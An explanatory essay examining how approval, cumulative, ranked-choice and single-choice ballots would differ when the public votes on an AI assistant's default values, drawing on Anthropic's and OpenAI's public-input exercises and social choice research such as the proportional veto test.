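# Approval Voting and Cumulative Voting for Choosing an AI Assistant's Default Values: Do They Give Broader Outcomes than Ranked or Single-Choice Votes?

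## How developers poll the public on an assistant's defaults

The staff of the company that builds an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, mostly decide how it behaves, including how blunt it is, what it refuses to do, and how it talks about religion or politics. Since 2023, two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have also asked members of the public how their assistants should behave and published the results.

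Polling the public on an assistant's defaults means holding some kind of vote, which needs a ballot and a counting rule. Scholars of voting have known since the eighteenth century that the same people with the same opinions can produce different winners under different rules. Approval voting and cumulative voting both let a person support more than one option. Their supporters hope that this favours broad outcomes, roughly those that people in many different groups can live with. An option with a large but narrow following might instead win a ranked or single-choice vote. Whether approval and cumulative voting do favour broad outcomes for an assistant's values depends a good deal on exactly what people are voting on.

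### What a default is

A default is what an assistant does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has said otherwise. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a long document called the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points". No user or business can switch off the document's hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions aimed at serious harm. Some defaults, such as tone, can shift on a hint in the conversation, while others, such as objectivity, change only on an explicit instruction. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found both kinds of default still in place.

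A user might ask an assistant "Is it wrong to eat meat?" with no other instruction. The assistant could set out the main positions without taking a side (*all sides*), give its own view with reasons (*own view*), or decline and tell the user that the question is theirs to settle (*decline*).

The developer has to choose a default even though users can ask for whichever of the three options they want. Someone who types only the bare question will still get some reply, and declining to answer is itself one of the three options. Users also have to realise that the assistant could have answered differently before they think to ask. OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts", and it invests in personalisation for that reason, but it still has to set a default for everybody who leaves the settings alone.

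### Four ballots for one question

Suppose three people vote on the meat question. Ana and Carla most want to hear the assistant's own view. Ben thinks a machine shouldn't have one and would rather it declined to answer. All three would accept a reply that sets out all sides.

| Voter | Order of preference | Finds acceptable | How they would spend ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | own view, all sides, decline | own view, all sides | own view 6, all sides 4 |
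| Carla | own view, all sides, decline | own view, all sides | own view 5, all sides 5 |
| Ben | decline, all sides, own view | decline, all sides | decline 10 |

In a **single-choice** vote, also called plurality, each person names one option and the most-named option wins. Here *own view* wins by two to one.

In a **ranked-choice runoff**, people rank the options. If no option has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest is eliminated and its ballots move to their next choice. This repeats until an option has a majority. *Own view* already has two of the three first places, so it wins immediately, and the second places, where all three voters put *all sides*, are never counted.

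In **approval voting**, each person marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. *All sides* gets three marks, *own view* gets two and *decline* gets one, so *all sides* wins.

**Cumulative voting** gives each person a fixed number of points to put on one option or divide among several, and the option with the most points wins. If each person has ten points, *own view* wins with 11, ahead of *decline* with 10 and *all sides* with 9. Ben gave all his points to his favourite, *decline*, and gets the option he likes least. If he had split them evenly between *decline* and *all sides*, *all sides* would have won with 14, ahead of *own view* with 11 and *decline* with 5.

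The example shows that the ballots collect different information. A single-choice ballot leaves out Ben's second preference, and a ranking includes it but doesn't show whether he can accept it. Three invented voters can't show how often a result like this occurs. It also isn't obvious that approval gives the better answer here, since two of the three voters prefer *own view*, and a majority that loses its first choice has reason to complain. The example is also too small to separate the runoff from single choice, because with three voters the two methods can differ only when first places tie.

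### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

The earlier of the two public exercises was a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, in which the developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution. During training, a grader model picks whichever of two responses better fits a given principle. In theory, changing the list changes the model. *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains that this direct link attracted the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic employees had compiled the existing list, and the public was now meant to supply another.

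*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the country by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In a pilot without the screening, participants got confused and submitted irrelevant statements. The screening was meant to prevent this, but it also limited the "public" to people who were already paying attention to AI.

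Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform, to vote agree, disagree, or pass on short statements and to add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them from Anthropic's constitution, and required everyone to cast at least 30 votes before writing a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, perhaps because their figure includes people whose data they later excluded as invalid.

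The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand, and kept 275. Most grounds for removal were routine, such as duplication or nonsense, but moderators also removed statements they judged technically infeasible or irrelevant to a constitution. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on those grounds, since a model can't report anything merely because a principle tells it to. That reasoning is understandable, but it meant that a few people removed an open policy question from the vote.

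Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their voting patterns, with 708 and 386 members in the uncleaned data. The researchers ordered the statements by a score that rewards agreement in both groups at once, and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas. They stopped there because Anthropic's own constitution had 95, and they didn't want to disrupt a training process that had worked with a list of that size. This cutoff happened to leave only statements with an estimated agreement of at least 72 percent within each group.

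Such a high threshold was workable because people mostly agreed. On half of the statements, the shares voting agree and disagree differed by at least 75 percentage points. Some statements, such as "AI should not give advice", failed for lack of support. Others failed because the groups split, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual rights above the common good. The researchers merged near-duplicates among the statements that passed and reworded the resulting list as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

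*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this amounts to "a kind of rule by the majority". This is partly right. Requiring 72 percent agreement in both groups is much stricter than requiring a majority, and it protects a group against principles it dislikes, provided that Polis identifies it as a group. But it doesn't help a minority get a principle of its own adopted.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in whether their constitution was the public's list or the company's. They scored almost the same on standard tests of language understanding (72.3 against 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 against 85.2). On a test for stereotyping, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. They slightly preferred the company's model on harmlessness, a difference Huang and colleagues call only just significant.

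The public's list contained a principle in favour of "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", which is close to *all sides* in the meat question. Yet when the researchers put questions from political opinion surveys to the two models, the public model's answers matched those of every political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. They believe this is because it refused to give an opinion more often. People had voted for balance, but on these questions the model's behaviour was closer to *decline*. The test may be partly responsible, because a multiple-choice survey leaves no room for a balanced account. The public model was more forthcoming on questions that evidence could settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why it wasn't, while the other model refused to answer. Even so, a winning principle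 affects behaviour only through training, which can change its effect.

The researchers made the final decisions throughout. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, openly lists these judgment calls, including some that the team came to regret. Anthropic was not obliged to use the result, and when it published the findings, Claude still ran on the constitution that employees had curated.

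### OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025

By February 2025, when it released *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the fuller exercise that followed in August. OpenAI asked people about answers, whereas Anthropic had asked about rules.

The company recruited roughly 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the others in countries such as Mexico, Kenya, the Netherlands and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each worked through 5 to 20 prompts that the researchers had selected because the ideal reply was a matter of opinion. One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each prompt, models had written four possible responses that reflected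 different ideas of a good answer. Participants ranked the four responses, explained their rankings, and scored a few criteria for what a response should do or avoid. They could also add their own criteria.

OpenAI used the rankings to check the Model Spec, not to elect a winning answer. The researchers had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same four responses in the order the document implied, then compared its rankings with people's. On average the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

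The 80 percent figure measures how far people agree with one model's reading of a loosely worded document, and OpenAI admits that another model might read the Spec differently. The company adds that its ranker had learned from human preference data before it applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught things that the automated method missed, such as how much participants valued an assistant recognising an indirect hint of suicidal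 intent, but this method won't scale to a much larger crowd. Participants didn't see the final proposals from either method, so nobody asked them whether OpenAI had understood them correctly.

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside. It warned that changes to higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to pass, which suggests that the public has the most say over defaults and the least over hard rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the adopted changes included new guidance on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists erotica and political content tailored to a particular audience as the two main areas that OpenAI held back.

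OpenAI worried that permissive rules on politics could allow manipulation on a mass scale, a danger no one could see by ranking four answers to a single prompt. That seems a decent reason not to simply follow the rankings. But it leaves participants unable to tell whether the company overruled them for safety or for convenience.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset built from the study and reported a follow-up in which 982 people, most of them from the original group, ranked three responses to each prompt. OpenAI does not appear to have announced another round of public input since then.

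### Why these ballots?

Both companies have, in effect, already picked a ballot. Anthropic's is close to approval voting, since participants could agree with as many statements as they liked and each "agree" counted in full. But an approval ballot shows every option to every voter, whereas a Polis participant typically voted on a few dozen statements, so the researchers had to estimate the missing votes in each group. The statements also weren't mutually exclusive, since an assistant can be both friendly and accurate, whereas it can give only one kind of reply to the meat question.

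OpenAI's ballot is a ranking, as a runoff's would be, although OpenAI never held a runoff. If Ana, Ben and Carla had taken part, their rankings would have shown that two of them preferred *own view*, but not whether *all sides* in second place meant "also fine" or just "less bad". Agree and disagree buttons would have recorded that all three accepted *all sides*, but not that the majority preferred *own view*.

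Neither company has offered much public argument for asking people what they prefer rather than what they accept, or the reverse. Anthropic says it chose Polis because both it and the Collective Intelligence Project had worked with the platform's team before. Right up to the launch, the team was debating whether to use All Our Ideas instead, and it had even built a prototype. That platform shows people two ideas at a time and asks which is better, so it would have recorded preferences instead of acceptance. Huang and colleagues defend their counting method as a safeguard against one group outvoting another, but they don't defend the question they put to voters. OpenAI explains why it showed people sample responses instead of the Spec itself, but not why it had them rank the responses instead of marking the acceptable ones.

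Neither exercise used cumulative voting. The closest method was the scoring of criteria in OpenAI's study, which Hitzig and colleagues describe as running from −10 for something a response should avoid to +10 for something it should do. These scores record how strongly a person feels, but participants could give every criterion a ten, whereas cumulative voting gives each person a fixed number of points to divide among the options.

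No binding vote took place either. Anthropic's exercise produced a research model, and OpenAI staff still approve every final change to the Model Spec. It is unclear whether any other developer has tried a cumulative ballot or promised in advance to abide by a result.

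## Deciding what counts as a broad outcome

"Broad" can describe an option that most people accept, one with decent support in every group, or one that no sizeable group ranks near the bottom. The same poll can have a different winner under each definition. Organisers should choose a definition before the poll, because once they have seen the votes they can pick whichever one makes the result look broad.

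### One default or a set of values

The organiser also has to know whether the poll should produce one default, as for the meat question, or a set of values, as for a constitution.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, match decisions in building an AI system to types of voting problem that theorists already study. They treat choosing a model's basic design as a single-winner problem and choosing a constitution as a multi-winner problem, in which the candidates are values and the winning set is the constitution. For a numerical threshold, such as how much bias a system may show before its developer must hold it back, they suggest rules based on the median answer, which a few extreme answers can barely move. For the mix of training data, they suggest "portioning", which produces a set of percentages. By the same reasoning, choosing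 a single default is a single-winner problem, and choosing the contents of a document like the Model Spec is a multi-winner one.

A set of defaults can be broad by including something for several groups, but a single default is broad only if many different people can accept it.

### Acceptance share

The simplest measure is the fraction of participants who find an option acceptable:

*acceptance share = people who accept the option ÷ people polled*

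In the meat example, *all sides* has an acceptance share of 3/3, *own view* has 2/3 and *decline* has 1/3. Someone who barely tolerates an option counts as much as someone who loves it. The share also doesn't show who the dissenters are. An acceptance share of 80 percent could mean that 80 percent of every group accepts the option, or that nearly everyone in a large group does and hardly anyone in a small one.

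### Group spread

To see how evenly acceptance is distributed, the organiser works out the acceptance rate within each group and then combines the rates. One way is to take the lowest rate. Another is to multiply the rates together. Suppose a poll has a group of 40 people and a group of 10:

| Option | Accept, group of 40 | Accept, group of 10 | Acceptance share | Lowest group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
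| P | 38 (95%) | 2 (20%) | 80% | 20% | 0.19 |
| Q | 24 (60%) | 6 (60%) | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| R | 32 (80%) | 5 (50%) | 74% | 50% | 0.40 |

P has the highest acceptance share, Q has the highest minimum across groups, and R has the highest product, so each could be called the broadest of the three.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, drafted guidelines for AI assistants with samples of the American public. They grouped people by traits such as age, gender and religion, and scored each response by its agreement rate in the group that agreed with it least. They built their first draft from the highest-scoring responses.

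Polis, the platform behind Anthropic's exercise, uses the product. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula:

*group-informed consensus = the product, over all groups, of (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)*

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing an extreme score. A group that hasn't voted on a statement counts as one half, and the added numbers pull groups with few votes toward that value. If 7 of 8 voters in one group agree and 1 of 3 in another, the score is 8/10 × 2/5, or 0.32. Huang and colleagues found scores from 0.04 to 0.96 for the statements in Anthropic's exercise, with an average of 0.64.

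A small group affects the product as much as a large one, so a single minority united against a statement can give it a low score even if everybody else supports it. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. If 80 percent of every group agree, the score is about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from polls with different numbers of groups aren't comparable.

Both versions of group spread depend on how the organiser divides people into groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no single right way to do this. Suppose 60 percent of men and 60 percent of women accept an option. Support is even across the sexes, but if the organiser groups people by how they voted, the 40 percent who reject the option may form their own group, with an acceptance rate near zero. Demographic groups are easier to explain to the public, but they can hide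 a disagreement that exists within every group.

### Coverage

For a set of values, the organiser can count the people who accept at least one:

*coverage = people who accept at least one option in the set ÷ people polled*

Suppose ten people choose two values for an assistant. Six accept both candour and brevity, and the other four accept only gentleness. Candour and brevity together cover 60 percent of the group, while candour and gentleness cover everyone, even though fewer people accept gentleness than brevity.

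Counting everyone who accepts at least one value in the set is a lenient test. The organiser can make it stricter by counting only people who accept two or more, or by using a condition from voting theory such as justified representation, which protects large groups that share a choice. Either way, the measure doesn't account for values in the set that people dislike.

Whether that matters depends on what the set is for. In *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) contrast a buffet with a university department's ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. Guests can skip dishes they dislike, so it is enough that everyone finds something to eat. Department members have to follow all ten guidelines, so it may matter more that no group strongly objects to a disproportionate number of them.

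An assistant's values fall between the two. Coverage is a sensible goal if the developer offers a menu of personalities, but if the values together shape every reply to people who keep the default settings, the set is closer to the supervision code. Anthropic's exercise tested each statement separately and set no requirement for the list as a whole. With its cut-off of 0.723, one participant in seven could in principle have disagreed with every statement on the list, if those people were spread evenly across both opinion groups.

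### The proportional veto test

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a standard based on what groups can block. An option fails if the members of a group with share *s* of the voters all prefer the same options to it, and those options make up more than a fraction 1 − *s* of the total. A larger group can therefore block an option by agreeing on fewer better ones. Moulin proved that at least one option always passes. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that this standard is the right way to define common ground, partly because it protects every possible group of voters without anyone having to define the groups first.

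Suppose ten people rank five options. Six put option A first and four put it last. The four are 40 percent of the voters, so A fails if they all prefer more than 60 percent of the options to it. They all prefer the other four options, which are 80 percent of the total, so A fails. A single-choice vote or a runoff would elect A because it has 60 percent of first places.

A group that ranks an option last can always block it if the group's share of the voters is more than 1 divided by the number of options. With five options, that means more than a fifth of the voters. In the meat example, which has three options, only Ben ranks *own view* last. He is exactly a third of the voters, so he can't block it, and *own view* passes. *All sides* passes too. *Decline* fails because Ana and Carla, two thirds of the voters, both rank it last.

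Chooi and colleagues measure how badly an option fails with a number they call the **critical epsilon**. For each group of voters, add its share of the electorate to the share of the options that all its members prefer, and subtract 1:

*excess = share of voters in the group + share of options they all prefer − 1*

An option's critical epsilon is the largest excess that any group has, or 0 if no group has a positive excess. Lower is better, and an option that passes scores 0. Option A scores 0.4 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.2, which means that 20% of the electorate, or two people out of ten, would have to leave the blocking group before it lost its veto. *Decline* scores 1/3.

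With five options the calculation is short. Each option has 15 possible sets of rivals, and for each set the organiser counts the people who rank every rival in it above the option. For long lists, Chooi and colleagues turn the search into a network-flow problem, which a computer can solve quickly without checking every possible group.

The list of options affects the result. If the organiser adds several rewordings of an option that a group likes, the group prefers a larger share of the list to the rival options, and its veto grows stronger. Chooi and colleagues let the organiser weight the options to allow for this, and they defend the result's dependence on the list with an example. A language model writes 99 neutral summaries of a debate and one that insults a minority. The minority can block the insult because it prefers 99 percent of the list. Under a voting rule that treats the neutral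 summaries as copies of one option, a slight majority that enjoyed the insult could elect it. The example is persuasive, but because the result depends on the list, participants have to accept the list, or the weights, as fair before they can learn much from the test.

Aziz and colleagues have extended the test to sets of options. If five options compete for two places, and more than half of the voters rank two of the options above two others, the two lower-ranked options cannot both win. At least one set always passes, but checking a given set can take far more computing than checking a single option.

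### The circularity problem

Acceptance share is the most natural measure of breadth, and it can't fairly decide between approval voting and its rivals:

1. The broadest outcome is the option that the largest share of people accept.
2. On an approval ballot, people mark exactly the options they accept.
3. Approval voting elects the option with the most marks.
4. So approval voting always elects the broadest outcome, and any other method can at best tie with it.

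The argument is valid, but its conclusion doesn't depend on poll results. A study that assumed honest ballots and scored methods by acceptance share would favour approval voting whatever its participants thought. Supporters of other methods could also choose a score on which their method can't lose, such as the share of people who get their favourite for single-choice voting, or total points for cumulative voting. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, finds a similar circularity in the claim that crowds make better ethical choices than individuals. The claim needs a standard for "better", and the crowd can't fall short if that standard is its own combined view.

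Acceptance share can still show how often a runoff or a single-choice vote misses the most widely accepted option, and by how many percentage points the winner falls short. An organiser would worry less about a gap of two points than a gap of twenty.

Group spread is only partly independent of acceptance share. Approval voting would elect P in the table above, which does worst on both versions of group spread, so approval voting can score badly on this measure. But an option that at least 60 percent of every group accept has an overall acceptance share of at least 60 percent, so the two measures tend to favour the same options. Group spread can't serve as a check when the organiser has already used it to pick the winner. Anthropic's researchers selected statements by multiplying the groups' agreement rates, so high agreement in both groups isn't evidence that the selection worked.

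One solution is to ask participants which options they could live with in a separate question, either elsewhere in the survey or in a later round. Researchers can then check whether people mark exactly the options they accept on their approval ballots. If many mark only their favourite, approval voting may elect an option that fewer people can live with than the runoff's winner.

Konya and colleagues similarly tested their finished guidelines on a further, larger sample of Americans. Overall support for the three sets of guidelines was between 75 and 81 percent, and at least 70 percent in every demographic group. Support for single clauses of the medical guidelines ranged from 63 to 81 percent, so the early agreement hadn't guaranteed equally strong support for every clause. Experts had revised the wording in between, which may explain part of the difference. The result is more independent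 than a first-round score would have been, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse, because Konya and colleagues had no rival guidelines to compare.

The other option is to collect rankings from the same people and run the veto test on those rankings. Approval and cumulative counts don't use rankings, so the test's definition doesn't guarantee either one a win. A runoff uses rankings, but it ignores how many people rank an option last. Chooi and colleagues have already used critical epsilon to compare several voting methods on simulated opinions.

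The rankings must come from the voters themselves. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows what can happen if an organiser constructs them from approval ballots instead. Three voters choose among options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. One approves *b* and *c*, one *b* and *d*, and one *c* and *d*. The organiser turns each ballot into a ranking by breaking ties arbitrarily, and happens to put *a* third every time. Each voter then vetoes a different last-place option, leaving only *a*, which nobody approved.

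Halpern and colleagues devised a veto principle that applies directly to approval ballots. It protects groups of flexible voters, who each approve at least a fraction *s* of the options, though not necessarily the same ones. If such a group's share of the electorate exceeds a certain threshold, at least one member should approve the winner. No rule can guarantee this with a threshold below 1 − *s*, and approval voting guarantees it only for groups larger than 1/(1 + *s*). For voters who approve half the options, the best possible threshold is a half and approval voting's is two thirds.

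An example with ten options shows why. Forty percent of voters approve only option *a*. The other 60 percent each approve five of the remaining nine, spread evenly, so each of the nine gets about 33 percent. Option *a* wins with 40 percent, though none of the other 60 percent approve it. This isn't simply a mistake, because *a* has the highest acceptance share. But approval voting always does best on that measure, since it picks the option with the most approvals, and here it falls short on another test that uses the same ballots. Halpern and colleagues found a different rule that weights each ballot by how many options it approves and reaches the best possible threshold for every *s*.

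### Reasons not to aim for breadth

An option can be widely acceptable because it commits to very little. *All sides* may win the meat question partly because nobody minds it, even if many users would learn more from an assistant that took a position and defended it. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes Recursive Public, a project whose organisers thought that too much emphasis on consensus could conceal the variety of people's opinions. They used language models to group related statements into a diagram instead of extracting the popular ones. The diagram was meant to start a discussion, and a developer who has to ship one default would still need some way to choose it.

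*Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) defines consensus in a way that builds in this caution. It models opinions as intervals on a line and looks for an interval that people can share. An interval's score rises when it includes positions that people hold and falls when it includes positions they don't. The paper concedes that the score could also penalise an interval for leaving out positions that people hold, which would count against a very narrow consensus.

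People can also agree for contradictory reasons. One participant might accept *decline* because she thinks assistants are biased in favour of meat eaters, and another because he thinks they are biased against meat eaters. At least one of them is mistaken and might vote differently after finding out. Counting both votes therefore overstates the evidence for *decline*.

Choosing the most widely accepted option can also override strong preferences. Suppose 90 percent of people mildly prefer a jokey tone when users describe an illness, and 10 percent, most of them seriously ill, find it unbearable. Acceptance share would favour the jokey tone. Baum cites a suggestion by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. Applying this idea requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which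 is hard. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade off, and Baum notes that any cap on how much such a value counts misrepresents what they believe.

A broad outcome can also be wrong, because an error that every group shares will score well on group spread. Konya and colleagues asked 273 Americans how an assistant should handle vaccine questions when there is no medical consensus or the public debate is heated. One response was that people shouldn't take "the vaccine" until proper human studies had taken place. Estimated agreement was 55 percent overall and at least 51 percent in each of seven groups by age, sex and religion. Another response, that assistants should rely heavily on sources such as the World Health Organization, also had 55 percent overall but only 49 percent among non-religious participants. The first response therefore ranks higher by the lowest-group measure,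 although vaccines go through trials in people before regulators approve them. The two-point difference means little in samples this small, and the final guidelines, which experts had helped to revise, included an instruction to use trusted sources.

These objections are reasons not to make breadth the only goal. An organiser can use breadth to rule options out and another criterion to choose among the rest. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using the veto test to exclude socially undesirable model designs without giving the public full control over the final choice. Chooi and colleagues suggest scoring the options that pass under an ordinary voting rule and picking the highest. On the meat question, this would exclude *decline* and leave *own view* and *all sides*. If the majority's preference then decided, *own view* would win, even though Ben can't accept it.

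### Choices that come before the vote

Baum's main argument is about AI systems that would take their ethics from society's combined views, but it also applies to polls. He argues that the designers must first decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Different decisions can make the AI behave very differently, so society has no single combined view for the designers to discover.

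In discussing whose views count, Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and that future generations can't take part. Animals can't vote either, though they have a lot at stake in the meat question, and Baum notes that robots that learned their values only from people might perpetuate the harm that factory farms do to animals.

Finding out people's views is no easier. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. She would choose the efficient setting if asked how a self-driving car should drive, but a car that learned from watching her would speed. Someone might likewise vote for *all sides* in a poll but press the assistant for its opinion every time.

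Baum cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of the danger in combining people's views. Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, so a vocal minority taught it vulgarities that many other people didn't want. One vote per person might have done better, though Baum warns that this can let a majority override a minority.

The designers can't hand these decisions to the participants either, because someone must first decide who gets to vote on them. Baum concludes that the case for deriving an AI's ethics from society is weaker than it looks, and that this strengthens the case for designers choosing an ethical view themselves.

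One reply is that a default chosen by staff rests on the same decisions, with only the staff's views counted. Baum largely concedes this. He writes that ethical views fixed in advance raise similar questions, such as whether to count future generations, and that how designers answer them can matter more than whether they consult society. He also acknowledges that consulting people can reduce how far designers impose their own views.

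The reply seems right for an assistant's defaults, since the developer has to set them whether or not it holds a poll. But Baum's argument does refute the idea that a poll relieves the developer of responsibility for the result. If a developer publishes its sample, questions and measure of breadth before the vote, outsiders can at least see which decisions it made itself.

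## Writing the options and the ballot

Before anyone votes, the organiser has to write the options, decide how many of them each person will see, and word the instructions. Any of these choices can change the winner, even if voters' opinions and the counting rule stay the same.

### Near-duplicate options

Suppose 50 people vote on the meat question. Twenty would accept only *all sides*, and eighteen would accept only *own view*. The other twelve prefer *decline* but would also accept *all sides*, their second choice. On a cumulative ballot with ten points each, these twelve give six to *decline* and four to *all sides*, while everybody else gives all ten to their favourite.

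*All sides* wins on all four ballots. The organiser then replaces it with two versions, *brief* and *detailed*, which set out the same positions at different lengths. Of the twenty people whose first choice was *all sides*, eleven prefer *brief* and nine prefer *detailed*. All 32 people who accepted *all sides* accept both versions, rank them next to each other, and split their points evenly between them.

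| Ballot | One version of *all sides* | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | *all sides* 20, *own view* 18, *decline* 12 | *own view* 18, *decline* 12, *brief* 11, *detailed* 9 |
| Ranked-choice runoff | *all sides* beats *own view* 32 to 18 | *brief* beats *own view* 32 to 18 |
| Approval | *all sides* 32, *own view* 18, *decline* 12 | *brief* 32, *detailed* 32, *own view* 18, *decline* 12 |
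| Cumulative | *all sides* 248, *own view* 180, *decline* 72 | *own view* 180, *brief* 124, *detailed* 124, *decline* 72 |

*Own view* now wins the single-choice and cumulative votes, although no voter has changed their mind. To win on points, one of the two versions would have needed more than 180 of the 248 points, or about 73 percent. In the runoff, *detailed* is eliminated first and its nine ballots move to *brief*. *Decline* is eliminated next, and its twelve ballots also go to *brief*. Approval voters can mark both versions, so neither version loses approvals because of the split.

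The runoff and approval voting avoid the problem only if enough people rank or mark more than one option. If the nine supporters of *detailed* had ranked only one option, *brief* would have stayed on 11 votes and been eliminated next. If the 32 approval voters had each marked only the version they preferred, with 16 for each, *own view* would have won with 18. Five of them marking both would be enough to prevent this, if the others divided evenly.

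The same thing happens in elections with human candidates. *An Experiment in Approval Voting*, about a trial ballot in a professional society, notes that two candidates with similar appeal can split a majority under single choice and let a minority candidate win. When a poll chooses several options, approval voting has a different weakness, which is that it can select the same idea twice. If the two options with the most approvals won, both versions of *all sides* would be chosen.

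Anthropic's researchers could leave some of the merging until after the vote, because people could agree with both a statement and its near-duplicate. In a single-choice or cumulative poll, the organiser has to merge near-duplicates before the vote. This takes some judgement, since a few people may care a lot about the difference. In the example, the two versions differ only in length, so the organiser could list *all sides* once and ask about length in a separate question.

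### Who writes the list, and how long it can be

Cities have experience with writing ballot options through participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) explains that residents usually propose projects, the organisers develop, merge and cost the proposals, and the public then votes on a shortlist. The organisers therefore have a good deal of power before voting starts, as Anthropic's moderators did. In OpenAI's study, participants could rank only responses that a model had written.

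No counting rule can elect an option that isn't on the list. Approval ballots can help reveal this problem, because a poll in which no option gets more than 30 percent approval suggests that the list is missing something. A single-choice vote or a runoff would still produce a winner from the same bad list, and the runoff's winner might even have a majority in the last round. The organiser should also include the present default so that participants can vote to keep it.

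It's less clear how many options a person can judge. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) cites the Estonian city of Tartu, where a shorter list of projects seemed to raise turnout and the city eventually capped the list at 25. Fairstein and colleagues ran trial votes with 10 and 20 projects, then asked participants simple questions about the vote they had just cast. The pass rate was nearly the same for both lists. This suggests that 20 options don't leave people too tired or confused to remember their votes, but it doesn't show that they weighed all 20 carefully.

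Projects have short titles, such as "More Night Buses to Oerlikon", but an assistant's reply may run to several paragraphs. A participant would need about twenty minutes to read 24 replies of 200 words each, before comparing them. Showing four responses per prompt, as OpenAI did, looks more realistic for whole replies, and a list of about twenty might work for one-line values.

### When each person sees only part of the list

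Few people will read hundreds of statements, so platforms such as Polis show each participant a selection. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan submitted 197 comments and voted on an average of about 10.6 each. If the platform picked comments at random, 1,000 participants voting at that rate would give each comment about 54 votes. That is enough for a rough estimate of the share of participants who accept it, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

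Coverage is much harder to estimate, because it depends on whether the same people accept two options. Halpern and colleagues give an example with three comments. Half of the voters accept only the first comment, and the other half accept only the second and third. Each comment has an acceptance share of 50 percent, but the first and second together cover everyone, while the second and third cover only half. The organiser can't detect this difference without showing two of the comments to the same person. The 197 comments in the Taiwanese discussion form 19,306 pairs, so if 1,000 people each voted on ten comments at random, only about two people would see any given pair.

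A somewhat larger sample wouldn't solve this. Halpern and colleagues study a standard called justified representation. A set of ten comments meets it if, whenever a tenth of the voters all accept the same comment, at least one of those voters accepts something in the set. They prove that if the organiser fixes in advance which comments people will see, the number of participants needed to meet this standard reliably can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. At that rate, doubling a long list would multiply the required sample by about 2,000.

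Their solution is to let early votes determine what later participants see. The platform starts with an arbitrary provisional set of comments and shows each new participant that set and some of the other comments. It then estimates whether swapping one of those other comments into the set would represent voters better, giving less weight to people who already accept several comments in the set. If so, it makes the swap and continues.

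Halpern and colleagues tested a refined version on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 participants, each voting on 20 comments. In 83 percent of cases, the chosen set met a stronger form of justified representation. The original participants had not voted on most comments, so the researchers first filled in the missing votes with predictions. They also removed every comment that more than 60 percent of people accepted, because these made the test too easy. A developer looking for widely acceptable values would keep those comments, so its task would probably be easier than the test.

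With this method, early voters influence what later voters see, so an organised group could try to vote first. Comments submitted late may also get too few votes to be represented fairly. Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline, which Polis has used before.

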